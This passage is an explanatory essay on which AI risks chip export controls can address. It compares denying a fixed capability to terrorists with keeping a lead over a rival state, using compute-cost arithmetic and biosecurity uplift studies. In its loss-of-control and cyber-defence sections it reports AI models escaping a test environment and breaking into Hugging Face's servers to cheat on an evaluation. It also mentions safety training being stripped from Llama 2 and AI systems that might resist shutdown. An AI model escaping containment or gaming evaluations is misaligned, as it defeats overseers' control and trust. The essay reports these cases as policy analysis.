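# Which risks can AI chip controls address? Denying a fixed capability versus keeping a lead

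## What do governments control when they control AI chips, and against which dangers?

AI chip controls are government restrictions on who may buy, own or use the specialised processors needed to build and run advanced AI systems. The best-known are American. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department prohibited sales to Chinese organisations of the chips most useful for AI, and tightly limited the machines and software for making them. It has rewritten the rules several times since. Supporters of such controls have different aims. Some want to keep dangerous abilities away from terrorists and criminals, some want to stay ahead of a rival state, and some want to lower the chance that people lose control of advanced AI. It is far from obvious that one set of restrictions can do all of this, because each danger has a different source.

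### What the chips do

A modern AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, that set how strongly each part of an artificial neural network responds to the other parts. Training is the search for good values for these weights. The developer feeds in a huge amount of text or other data, the network predicts (say) the next word, and a program adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. The program repeats this until the predictions stop improving or the budget is spent. The work consists of multiplications and additions, and AI chips specialise in doing a great many of them at once. Most AI chips descend from the GPU (graphics processing unit), which engineers first designed for drawing video games.

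Once the weights exist, the same kind of chip runs the model, doing the multiplications that turn a user's question into an answer. Engineers call this inference.

One multiplication or addition of this kind is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation ("floating point" means the decimal point can sit anywhere in the number). Researchers measure a training run in total FLOP and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) use an estimate that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. An Nvidia H100, the standard high-end AI chip of that period, peaks at about 990 trillion FLOP per second, and they assume that a real training run gets about 30% of the peak. At that rate a single H100 would need a little over 2,000 years to train GPT-4, which is why developers train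 leading models on thousands of chips at once. A set of 20,000 H100s would need about 39 days.

Running one copy of a large model takes a few dozen chips, by the same authors' rough guess. But a popular service runs a vast number of copies at once, and Amazon's cloud business estimated a few years ago that running models, or inference, made up 90% of its AI workload. So deployment takes little compute per user but most of the world's AI compute in total. Much of the argument over chip controls depends on this difference.

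Governments care about compute because using more of it has produced better models. The compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010, and grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years. Researchers found "scaling laws", smooth curves that relate a model's prediction error to its size, its data and its training compute. Developers can use them to forecast a bigger model's error before paying to train it. The curves are less reliable for particular skills, because a model can be poor at a task that the next larger model does well.

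### Why chips and not something else

An AI developer needs compute, data, algorithms (the recipes for training) and skilled people, and uses them to produce a model's weights. A government that wants to limit AI could in principle restrict any of these.

Algorithms, datasets and model weights are hard to control because they can be copied. Once somebody has published an algorithm or a dataset, deleting the original does nothing about the copies. The US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Its export controls on cryptography in the 1990s also failed, and had largely gone by 2000, after the knowledge spread through academic papers and free software. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) draws a parallel with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Secret weights are safer, but a thief needs to succeed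 only once, and the developer cannot get them back in any useful sense.

Chips are physical objects. While one person is using a chip's capacity, nobody else can use it, and whoever physically holds the chip can unplug it. An intruder who breaks into a data centre loses access as soon as the operator notices and removes him. Sastry and colleagues call this property excludability, and they name three other properties.

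AI chips are detectable, at least in large numbers. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and sits in an industrial building that needs permits and a power connection. Satellite images can show such buildings but not which model is running inside, and a determined government could put a data centre underground or hide it in another industrial site. Detection therefore gives inspectors little more than a list of places to ask about.

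Chips are also quantifiable, since an official can count them and look up each one's speed, memory and connection bandwidth. A country's AI talent is harder to measure, because the best available numbers are things like citation counts.

Very few firms can make AI chips. Taiwan's TSMC held about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced manufacturing in 2020, and Samsung held the rest. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon and which only ASML of the Netherlands can build. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPU designs. These shares are a few years old and China is working hard to change them, but the supply of AI chips still looks concentrated compared with that of nuclear technology, where each of the sensitive goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

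Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties, and nothing else in AI development scores nearly as well. Trained models are also highly concentrated, because few organisations can produce a leading one, but a model is very hard to detect or count once it exists. Controls on AI chips leave nearly all other chip users unaffected, since data-centre AI chips were only about one in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2022.

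These authors compare AI chips to uranium at length, but they concede that the analogy has an obvious weakness. Highly enriched uranium has few uses, so a government that finds some knows roughly what to worry about, whereas a rack of AI chips could be used to design a drug, recommend videos or plan a cyberattack.

*The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that chips are also a popular target because compute suits the habits of export-control agencies, which write rules as numerical thresholds and enforce them through shipping licences. It adds that the scaling laws then supplied a convenient single number for how advanced a model is. That number leaves out data and algorithms, which also matter. The warning is fair, because the four properties show only that a government can control chips, not that doing so will stop any particular harm.

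### Where a control can act

A chip passes through several hands between the factory and the finished model, and a government can step in at each of them.

The earliest point in the supply chain that governments can control is the tools used to design and make chips. A country that cannot buy lithography machines, design software or precision optics has great difficulty making its own advanced chips. Controls on these tools take years to have their full effect. Some engineers think older machines could also make advanced chips, though much less efficiently.

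The next point of control is the sale of finished chips, where exporters need a licence to ship to certain buyers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats the American controls on chips and equipment since October 2022 as the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime. Buyers respond by smuggling chips or by linking larger numbers of weaker chips that the rules don't cover.

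Once a chip is sold, the government can't keep track of it without some way to monitor or control installed hardware. A mild measure would be a public register of who owns which chips. A stronger one would be to require chips to carry a digital licence that a regulator renews periodically, without which the chip slows down or stops. Sastry and colleagues are wary of this idea because hackers could exploit a remote off-switch, and they reserve it for cases where the expected harm is extremely high.

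Developers can also rent chips, and most do, paying a cloud company and working over a network. Lawyers and officials call this remote access, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre without receiving the chips, software or technology. For years, US export rules didn't cover renting because the cloud company shipped nothing to the customer. A US rule of 16 November 2026 now requires licences for large rentals to companies from China and certain other countries. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign data centre must also get authorisation before it starts using hardware it already has for such rentals.

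The last point of control is the large training run itself. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, made developers report any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data the threshold was 10^23, because a small specialised model might help somebody design a pathogen. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing regimes and finds that all of them leave a gap by attaching duties to training compute and not to inference. A finished model can also be modified with little compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that fine-tuning, a short round of further training on new examples, usually takes under 1% of the compute used to train the original.

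All of these controls work best on large factories, shipments, clusters and training runs. How much that matters depends on which actors the government fears.

### Who the dangerous actor is

**Misuse by small groups.** A terrorist cell, a criminal gang or one person with a grudge has modest money and no data centre, but does not need to train a model because it can use one that somebody else built. The usual fears are biological weapons and cyberattacks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, cite a test in which an OpenAI model did better than 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology lab protocols. They also note that several developers added safeguards to their 2025 models because they could not rule out giving real help to novices. It is harder to tell how much AI would help. Getting hold of materials and doing the lab work remain serious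 obstacles. Early experiments comparing people with and without AI found little or no effect, though a later one, on stand-in tasks and with the safeguards off, found a substantial effect. In cyberattacks, as of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues saw AI mostly speeding up familiar methods. They also point out that an attacker with a capable open-weight model can work offline, beyond anyone's oversight. Safeguards inside such a model are not much of a barrier. In 2023, researchers stripped the safety training out of Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and a single GPU.

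**A rival state's advantage.** The actor here is a government, along with its armed forces and their suppliers, and for American policy that mostly means China. Del Sozzo (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, describes the purpose of the US controls as constraining advances in the military and commercial systems of potential adversary countries. Commercial systems matter because a stronger economy can pay for a stronger army. A state of this size has billions to spend and can wait. It can stockpile before a rule takes effect, as China reportedly did with chipmaking equipment, and it can build its own supply chain if foreigners cut it off. A terrorist group needs only one successful attack, but a state competes with other states, so the size of the gap between them matters as well as what each can do.

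**Loss of human control.** Here the danger comes from an AI system and whoever built it or let it loose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which advanced AI systems operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. People might drift into this by handing over more and more decisions, or a system might work against its overseers to pursue its own goal. It would most likely start at a leading developer, because the most capable systems first exist there. The clearest recent example came from one such developer, OpenAI. According to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026), the company confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for publishing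 AI models. The models did this to cheat on an evaluation, without being told to.

That was a security breach rather than a full loss of control, since OpenAI found out and stepped in. Experts disagree about how strongly such episodes suggest that a full loss of control could happen. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, rates loss-of-control scenarios as only weakly plausible on present evidence, but still recommends that governments monitor the abilities that would make them possible. If the system most likely to escape is in an American laboratory, a rule about exports to China does not cover the chips it runs on.

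Suppose a rule holds a rival state's largest cluster to 10,000 chips while the leader's has 100,000. That helps the leader keep its lead, but even a hundred-to-one ratio would not deny a dozen people with a grievance a particular ability, such as getting help with a pathogen, if they could get it from a model running on one server. A server with eight H100s draws about ten kilowatts and can run many of the open-weight models that anyone may download. Even the November 2026 rule on renting starts at the equivalent of about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), so this server is at around 1% of the threshold.

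## How does denying a fixed capability differ from keeping a lead?

A given AI capability gets cheaper for everyone, so over a few years the same chip rule can keep a rival state behind while a small group gets a capability the government hoped to deny it.

### Three goals, and when each has failed

The fixed-capability goal is to keep certain actors, or everyone, from getting a given capability, however far the frontier has moved. The frontier means the most capable AI systems at a given moment and their developers. One such capability is guiding a novice through every step of making a dangerous virus. The goal applies to whichever actors the government fears, such as terrorists, criminals and perhaps small hostile states. To know whether the policy is working, officials have to find out what those actors can do, not how good the leading laboratory's models are. The goal fails the first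 time one of these actors gets the capability. Speeding up the leading developer can't undo that failure, although better defences could make it less deadly.

The frontier-relative goal is to keep a gap between the leader and a rival, whatever level either has reached. It restricts only the rival. Officials can measure the gap in model test scores, total compute, chip generations or months. The goal fails when the gap shrinks below the size the government wanted. The rival may well learn to make the virus in the meantime, but that isn't a failure as long as the leader has advanced by the same amount.

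A capability ceiling is a limit on how capable an AI system anyone may build, including the leading developers. Officials would have to know how capable the most advanced system anywhere is, even if it is secret. The ceiling fails if any developer passes it, and the leading developers are the most likely to because they are closest. Export controls alone can't enforce a ceiling because they don't restrict the exporting country's own laboratories. Most people who want a ceiling fear losing control of AI, though others with the same fear would prefer that a careful developer stay far ahead.

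A fixed-capability goal and a ceiling are both defined by a level of capability, but only a ceiling forbids everyone, including the leader, to build a model that reaches it. Under a fixed-capability goal, an American laboratory may build a model that could help with the virus, provided it keeps that help away from the wrong people.

A rule can set a fixed number without having a fixed-capability goal. A maximum processing speed for chips sold to China describes the chip, and a government can use the same number to pursue any of these goals. For example, American policy since 2022 has paired a fixed limit on chips with the aim of a growing lead.

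### A set gap or the largest possible gap

Before 2022, American officials generally tried to stay one or two generations ahead in key technologies, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026). In 2018, for example, the first Trump administration restricted sales of only some of the newest manufacturing equipment and targeted particular Chinese chipmakers.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced the end of this policy in September 2022. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project* (Sullivan, 2022), he described the old approach as a "sliding scale" that required staying only a couple of generations ahead. He said the United States now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. The October controls followed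 three weeks later.

Both policies are defined relative to the frontier, but they work very differently. To keep a set gap, the government has to loosen its limits as its own industry advances. Once American firms move to a new generation of chips, an older one becomes safe to sell. Officials can tell whether they have succeeded by comparing the gap with the target.

A government that wants the largest possible lead has no fixed target, so it never reaches a point where it can relax. Any measure that widens the lead helps, so cost is the only limit. It is also hard to tell whether the policy has failed, since the lead could always have been larger. Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, complains that nobody did a cost-benefit analysis of the October 2022 controls and that their defenders can't say what the controls have gained. Triolo is a partner in a business consultancy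 and dislikes most of the controls, but the complaint is reasonable for a goal without a number.

He also documents how quickly the numbers in the rules went out of date. In October 2022, the United States drew the line for "advanced" logic chips at the 16 and 14 nanometre manufacturing generations, when the leading factories were already at 7 and 5. Nvidia then modified its AI chips to fit under the performance limits, and officials tightened the limits a year later. Nvidia's next modified chip, the H20, was very good at running models, and in April 2025 the second Trump administration required licences for that too. One would expect a largest-gap policy to lower the limits like this each time a product gets under them, whereas a sliding scale would have raised them.

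Sullivan's speech also hinted at a different aim. He praised the sanctions on Russia for forcing it to use dishwasher chips in military equipment, and he said that export controls could over time degrade an adversary's battlefield capabilities. That aim concerns how well Russia can fight, whatever happens at the frontier. Triolo reports the view of Kevin Wolf, a former senior official at BIS (the Commerce Department bureau that writes export controls), that export controls were never designed to preserve American technological dominance.

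The second Trump administration has since moved back towards a set gap, by agreeing to sell China chips roughly 18 months behind the best. But the size of a gap depends on how it is measured. A chip that is a generation behind Nvidia's best can still be better than anything China makes. Total compute is probably a better measure, and AI Frontiers puts the American advantage at around 10 to 1, with a plausible range of 9 to 12. But total compute is much harder to check. For 2025, the Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. When estimates of one company's output differ fourfold, officials could easily think they were maintaining a gap that had already narrowed.

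### Why a capability gets cheaper

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a simple model of what happens to both leaders and followers as AI improves. A developer starts with an investment of *i* dollars. Hardware price performance, written f_h, converts the dollars into a number of operations. Algorithmic efficiency, written f_a, converts the operations into a model with performance *p*. Putting the steps together gives

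p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Pilz and colleagues use "compute efficiency" to mean the whole conversion from dollars to performance. They use "performance" to mean something a researcher can measure directly, such as how often a model predicts the next word correctly. A capability is something a person can do with the model, such as writing working software. A capability can appear suddenly even though performance tends to rise smoothly.

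AI development becomes more efficient each year as engineers build better chips and researchers find better ways to train models. Someone who wants a particular level of performance can reach it for less money than before, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Someone who spends the same amount as last year gets a better model, which they call the performance effect. Both effects come from the same improvements, so neither occurs without the other.

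The cost of training a model to a fixed level of capability has fallen steeply. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a nearly fourfold fall each year. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of that.

Pilz and colleagues then describe how three kinds of developer reach a "Capability X" at different times. A large investor gets it first. After further improvements, a company with a moderate budget can train a model that has it, and eventually an individual can. By then, the large investor has a much better model.

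Some arithmetic makes the consequence for policy clearer. Suppose training a model with a given capability costs C today, an actor has a budget B, and compute efficiency improves by a factor g every year. After t years the cost has fallen to C/g^t. Setting that equal to B and solving for t gives

t = ln(C/B) / ln(g).

If the capability costs $1 billion today and a group has $10 million, then C/B is 100. The group must wait 3.3 years if g = 4 and 2.2 years if g = 8. A group with $100,000, a hundredth of that budget, would wait only twice as long, because the wait is proportional to the logarithm of C/B.

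Now add a rival state whose developer spends $100 million against the leader's $1 billion. Assume that performance is logarithmic in compute, so that each tenfold increase in compute, or in how efficiently a developer uses it, adds 10 points to a model's score. Let the leader start at 50 points, the level at which the dangerous capability appears. With g = 4 and constant budgets, the scores develop like this:

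| Developer's budget | Today | After 1.7 years | After 3.3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, $1 billion | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Rival, $100 million | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Small group, $10 million | 30 | 40 | 50 |

The leader stays 10 points ahead of the rival throughout. A chip control that kept the rival at a tenth of the leader's compute would have met the goal of keeping a lead throughout the period. But it would also have let the rival reach the dangerous capability after 1.7 years and the small group reach it after 3.3 years.

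Faster progress shortens the lead in time but doesn't change the gap in scores. A 10 to 1 ratio puts the rival ln(10)/ln(g) years behind, which is 20 months at g = 4 and 13 months at g = 8. Growing budgets shorten the lead further. Bengio and colleagues report that the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If both sides keep that up, and better algorithms add another threefold a year, a 10 to 1 advantage gives a lead of about ten months. How much that lead matters depends on what the leader can do in that time.

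### What a control would have to do over time

In the model, a chip control either makes each operation more expensive for its target or caps the number of operations the target can perform. If a control makes compute ten times as expensive for the small group, it adds a one-time delay of 1.7 years at g = 4. To keep the group below the capability permanently, the government would have to quadruple the price every year.

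A cap on training compute has the same problem. Suppose a model needs 10^25 FLOP to reach the dangerous capability today, and better algorithms cut that requirement to a third each year. After five years, 4 × 10^22 FLOP is enough. A single server with eight H100 chips could do that training in about seven months, under the same chip speed assumptions that gave 2,000 years for GPT-4 on one H100. To deny the capability by limiting compute, a government would therefore have to police individual servers.

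A government that wanted only to keep a set lead could let the cap rise instead. If the leader's largest training runs grow fivefold a year, the rival's cap can too, and after five years it can be about 3,000 times higher. By then, a government that wanted to deny a fixed capability would have cut its cap by a factor of about 240. The two caps would have started out the same but would now differ by a factor of more than 700,000. This is the main reason to doubt that one number in a regulation can serve both purposes for long.

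Besides the small-server problem, a capability ceiling requires everyone's cap to fall, including the leader's, while the number of people who could break the ceiling keeps growing. Pilz and colleagues make this point about proposals for leading developers to pause together when their models become too dangerous. They expect a pause to work only while few actors can build such models. As the pause continues, the access effect lets more outsiders build them, until a government would need global coordination and strict oversight of compute to maintain the pause. They think even that might not be enough.

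### Exceptions to the constant gap

The rival's constant 10-point lag depends on the assumption that performance is logarithmic in compute. Pilz and colleagues discuss several cases in which a lead shrinks, or matters more or less than its size suggests.

Some tasks have a performance ceiling, set by the task itself rather than by law. Computers have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model would add little. Near such a ceiling the leader stops gaining while everyone else keeps catching up, so the gap closes even if the leader makes no mistakes. Steeply diminishing returns have a similar effect. Researchers have found a hard technical limit only in a toy experiment, and think most applications are far from one. But a practical limit may come much earlier. Once a model gives a terrorist all the help he needs to make one kind of weapon, a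 better model doesn't help him much more.

In winner-takes-all markets, a leader can keep its position after losing its performance advantage. Google, for instance, built its chatbot into its search engine and office software, which makes switching inconvenient for customers even if another company's model is as good. So a country's share of the world market is a poor guide to whether its models are still ahead.

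In zero-sum contests, by contrast, a tiny advantage can bring most of the reward. A trading firm whose program is a fraction of a second faster than the others takes the profit. Pilz and colleagues also list lawsuits and competition for audiences as examples. Some military contests, such as codebreaking or drone duels, look similar, and a rival with an only slightly worse model might lose badly.

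Their model also makes assumptions that don't hold in the real world, as they point out. It keeps budgets constant, but AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the largest companies. It gives everyone the same improvements in efficiency, but frontier developers have become secretive. OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about the design and training of GPT-4 in 2023. Both facts suggest the largest developers pull further ahead of the small ones than the example implies.

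The formula's remaining assumption is that people use only models they have trained themselves. Small groups don't need to train their own, so for them the formula gives the longest plausible wait. Their actual wait lasts only until a well-funded developer publishes a model with the capability or someone steals one.

A lead can still help indirectly against small groups. Pilz and colleagues suggest that developers with better models could find and fix software vulnerabilities before anyone with a weaker model exploits them. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a worse one.

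### How fast compute efficiency improves

The hardware part of g is fairly uncontroversial. Research cited by Pilz and colleagues found that the price performance of GPUs used for machine learning doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, a factor of about 1.4 a year. Chips that calculate with shorter numbers improved it by up to another factor of ten over the period, but that kind of gain is hard to repeat.

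Algorithmic progress is harder to estimate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives three similar figures. The research group Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, which means efficiency grows 2.8 times a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that it grows about 4 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues found growth of about 3 times a year after removing the effect of falling hardware prices. Bengio and colleagues cite a range of 2 to 6 times a year from a 2024 study.

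Other estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* estimates that the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of several each year, and possibly by ten or more. The highest figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that has long warned about advanced AI. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a researcher took a range of scores on a benchmark index and measured how quickly the minimum compute used to reach each score fell. The average was a factor of about 60 a year, with each score weighted by the researcher's own judgement.

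Multiplying each algorithmic estimate by 1.4 to account for hardware gives g. The formula then gives the time until a group can afford a capability that costs 100 times its current budget.

| Yearly fall in training compute | Whose estimate | g | Years to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Bengio and colleagues, low end | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| 3 times | Gundlach and colleagues | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| 6 times | Bengio and colleagues, high end | 8.5 | 2.2 |
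| 10 times | Epoch AI, upper figure | 14 | 1.7 |
| 60 times | MIRI | 85 | 1.0 |

The estimates differ partly because researchers are measuring different things. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) separates two approaches. One is to look for later models that match an old score with less compute, which corresponds to the access effect. The other is to fix a compute budget and track how the best score rises, which corresponds to the performance effect. MIRI measured the access effect, specifically for developers catching up with someone else. These developers can train on a stronger model's outputs (distillation) and copy methods that others have already tested. A small group or a rival is in this position, so the catch-up rate is the one that matters for denying a fixed capability.

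Even so, 60× per year is probably too high. A commenter under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* calls it an overestimate and considers rates of 16× to 26× for particular score levels reasonable or perhaps slightly high. The commenter also thinks 3× is too low for catching up, because such estimates cover the main training run but omit distillation and the later stages of training.

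Small developers may also gain less than any of these numbers imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes. Researchers replaced an older type of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, and then trained models of a given size on more data (Chinchilla scaling). Both changes help more as compute grows. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* infers that the gains would have looked much smaller if developers had not kept increasing their compute. If so, a group with a modest budget got only part of the improvement that a large laboratory did.

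That finding rests on extrapolation and covers only the main training run, so it doesn't tell us much about distillation. The most defensible guess seems to be that someone catching up would wait one and a half to three years for the cost to fall a hundredfold. Only an estimate in which costs fall very slowly would give a government even five years of delay.

### Two earlier ways of sorting the dangers

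Other writers divide the problem in ways that only partly match the three goals. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) start from rival states, "rogue actors" (terrorists and small pariah states) and loss of control. They propose three lines of effort, called deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness.

Nonproliferation aims to deny a fixed capability. Hendrycks and colleagues want to limit what terrorists can do because terrorists are unpredictable and hard to deter. They would control AI chips like enriched uranium, with licences, inspections and chips that check their own location. They defend this by pointing out that a model's training compute correlates at over 95% with its benchmark performance. But the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score falls at least roughly threefold every year, which the correlation doesn't account for. The amount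 of enriched uranium needed for a bomb doesn't fall like this. Their other measures, which protect model weights from theft and build safeguards into AI services, don't have this weakness.

Even their discussion of rogue actors mixes up the two goals. Their example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that buys chips legally and reroutes them to China, which is neither a terrorist group nor a small pariah state. Stopping that shipment might well be worthwhile, but mostly to keep a lead over China.

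Competitiveness means strengthening one's own side, by making chips at home and bringing AI into the army and the economy, and doesn't require holding anybody back. Deterrence is closer to the frontier-relative question, but it leads to the opposite conclusion from Sullivan's. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any state that makes a bid for AI dominance, starting with spying and tampering and escalating, if necessary, to missile strikes on data centres. They say superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage. If they are right, pursuing the largest possible lead is dangerous because the prospect of success would provoke sabotage.

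They have little faith in a voluntary ceiling. Armed forces want the capabilities that a moratorium would forbid, they argue, and without a way to check compliance, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They instead expect mutual sabotage to delay superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly everything). This is a kind of ceiling, but it depends on threats, and because it has no agreed level, it also relies on each side correctly guessing how much the other will tolerate.

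The other classification comes from RAND, an American research organisation. Mitre (2025) presented it to a Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, drawing on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd. The classification lists problems concerning artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks, without assigning a policy to each.

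"Wonder weapons" are sudden breakthroughs that give the first country to make them a big advantage, such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim can't strike back. A lead matters for these weapons, and its necessary size depends on how quickly the other side can copy them. "Systemic shifts" are slower changes in what makes a country powerful. Mitre says that countries that are good at adopting a technology have tended to do better militarily than those that discover it first. A frontier-relative goal could still make sense for these shifts, but it would need to measure the gap in how countries use AI, because a lead in the best model might not produce a lead in use.

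The risk from "empowered nonexperts", people whom AI helps to make dangerous weapons, calls for denying a fixed capability. "Artificial entities" are systems that act on their own and might resist being switched off. A ceiling on capability would address the risk from them directly, but someone who trusted the leader to be careful could argue for keeping a lead.

Mitre's last problem is "instability", the chance that the race itself starts a conflict. He warns that governments may act on what they believe a rival can do, even if they are wrong. With a set gap, the rival at least knows roughly what to expect. If the leader's policy is to get the largest possible lead, the rival has to guess how far the leader means to go and may act before finding out.

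## Can chip controls keep dangerous capabilities from small groups?

Chip controls probably can't keep a dangerous AI capability from small groups for long, because a group that downloads a finished model needs very few chips to run it. People who treat misuse as a matter of denying a fixed capability usually have an argument like this in mind:

1. To cause a certain kind of mass harm, a small group needs an AI system with a certain capability.
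2. The level it needs stays the same while the frontier moves on.
3. One group is enough to cause the harm.
4. So a control has to keep the capability from every such group, indefinitely.

All three premises are open to dispute, and the answers differ between biology and cyberattacks.

### How much does AI help a novice?

The argument holds only if a lack of AI capability is what keeps a malicious group from getting a weapon. In biology, the evidence for this depends heavily on whether researchers tested people at a computer or in a lab.

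Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks to do on a computer. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using the internet also had scores on four of the task sets, and novices with AI beat them on three. The models alone often did better than novices using them. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives the scores on one test of 322 hard questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Experts averaged 22%, novices with AI got 28%, and the latest models alone got 55% to 61%.

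In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little lab experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped lab and a stated goal for each task, but no instructions.

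Four of the 77 people with AI finished the three core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at cell culture, the skill of keeping cells alive and growing (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), but even that difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks in an unplanned analysis and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI slightly lowering the success rate or more than doubling it. People with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

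So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. But a fourfold effect like the one in the computer study looks unlikely for these models. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

The models frequently gave participants wrong advice, according to a Homeland Security News Wire summary of a review of the chat transcripts by RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio. The trial therefore doesn't show that the main barrier is manual skill, which a chatbot can't supply. Better models would remove the barrier of wrong advice, and considerably better ones have come out since the trial. The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. A terrorist would have to find a lab and materials without attracting attention, but he could take years over the work and might start with some training.

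The evidence therefore doesn't show that AI has already given novices this ability. A somewhat better model might, and in that case there is still a capability for chip controls to deny.

### Does the dangerous level stay the same?

How capable an AI model a group needs to cause harm depends on its other resources. If lab equipment gets cheaper and genetic techniques get easier, a weaker model is enough, so the dangerous level of capability can fall even if AI doesn't improve. Hindustan Times describes this as already happening, with gene-editing tools and cheap kits sold online.

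Better defences, however, raise the model capability an attacker needs. If defenders use the best models to protect themselves, an attack that would work today may fail in two years.

A temporary lead could fairly plausibly give defenders enough time to prepare for cyberattacks, because a software company can fix a flaw and send the repair to every customer within days. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a spike in disclosures of security flaws after Anthropic's Claude Mythos appeared, and signs that AI is finding flaws at scale. Open-weight models help defenders too. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

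If defences keep improving like this, the risk of cyber misuse depends partly on how far attackers' models trail defenders' models, and a policy that lengthens this lag does lasting good. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) similarly describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, when defenders can use the best systems before attackers get something similar without safeguards.

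But a repair protects only the people who have installed it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an October 2026 finding that an open-weight model could turn published security fixes for a web browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. Defenders who find flaws faster will also have to deliver repairs faster. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted in The Next Web, points out that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

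Defence looks harder in biology, as Pilz and colleagues suspected, because a leading laboratory can't protect everyone from a new virus with a software update. The first Covid-19 vaccines were the fastest ever developed, but they took most of a year and then had to be manufactured and distributed. Governments are trying to shorten that time. The United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, partly to speed up work on vaccines and medicines, with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Until such efforts succeed, it seems reasonable to treat the dangerous level of capability in biology as roughly fixed, or falling.

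### Is one group enough?

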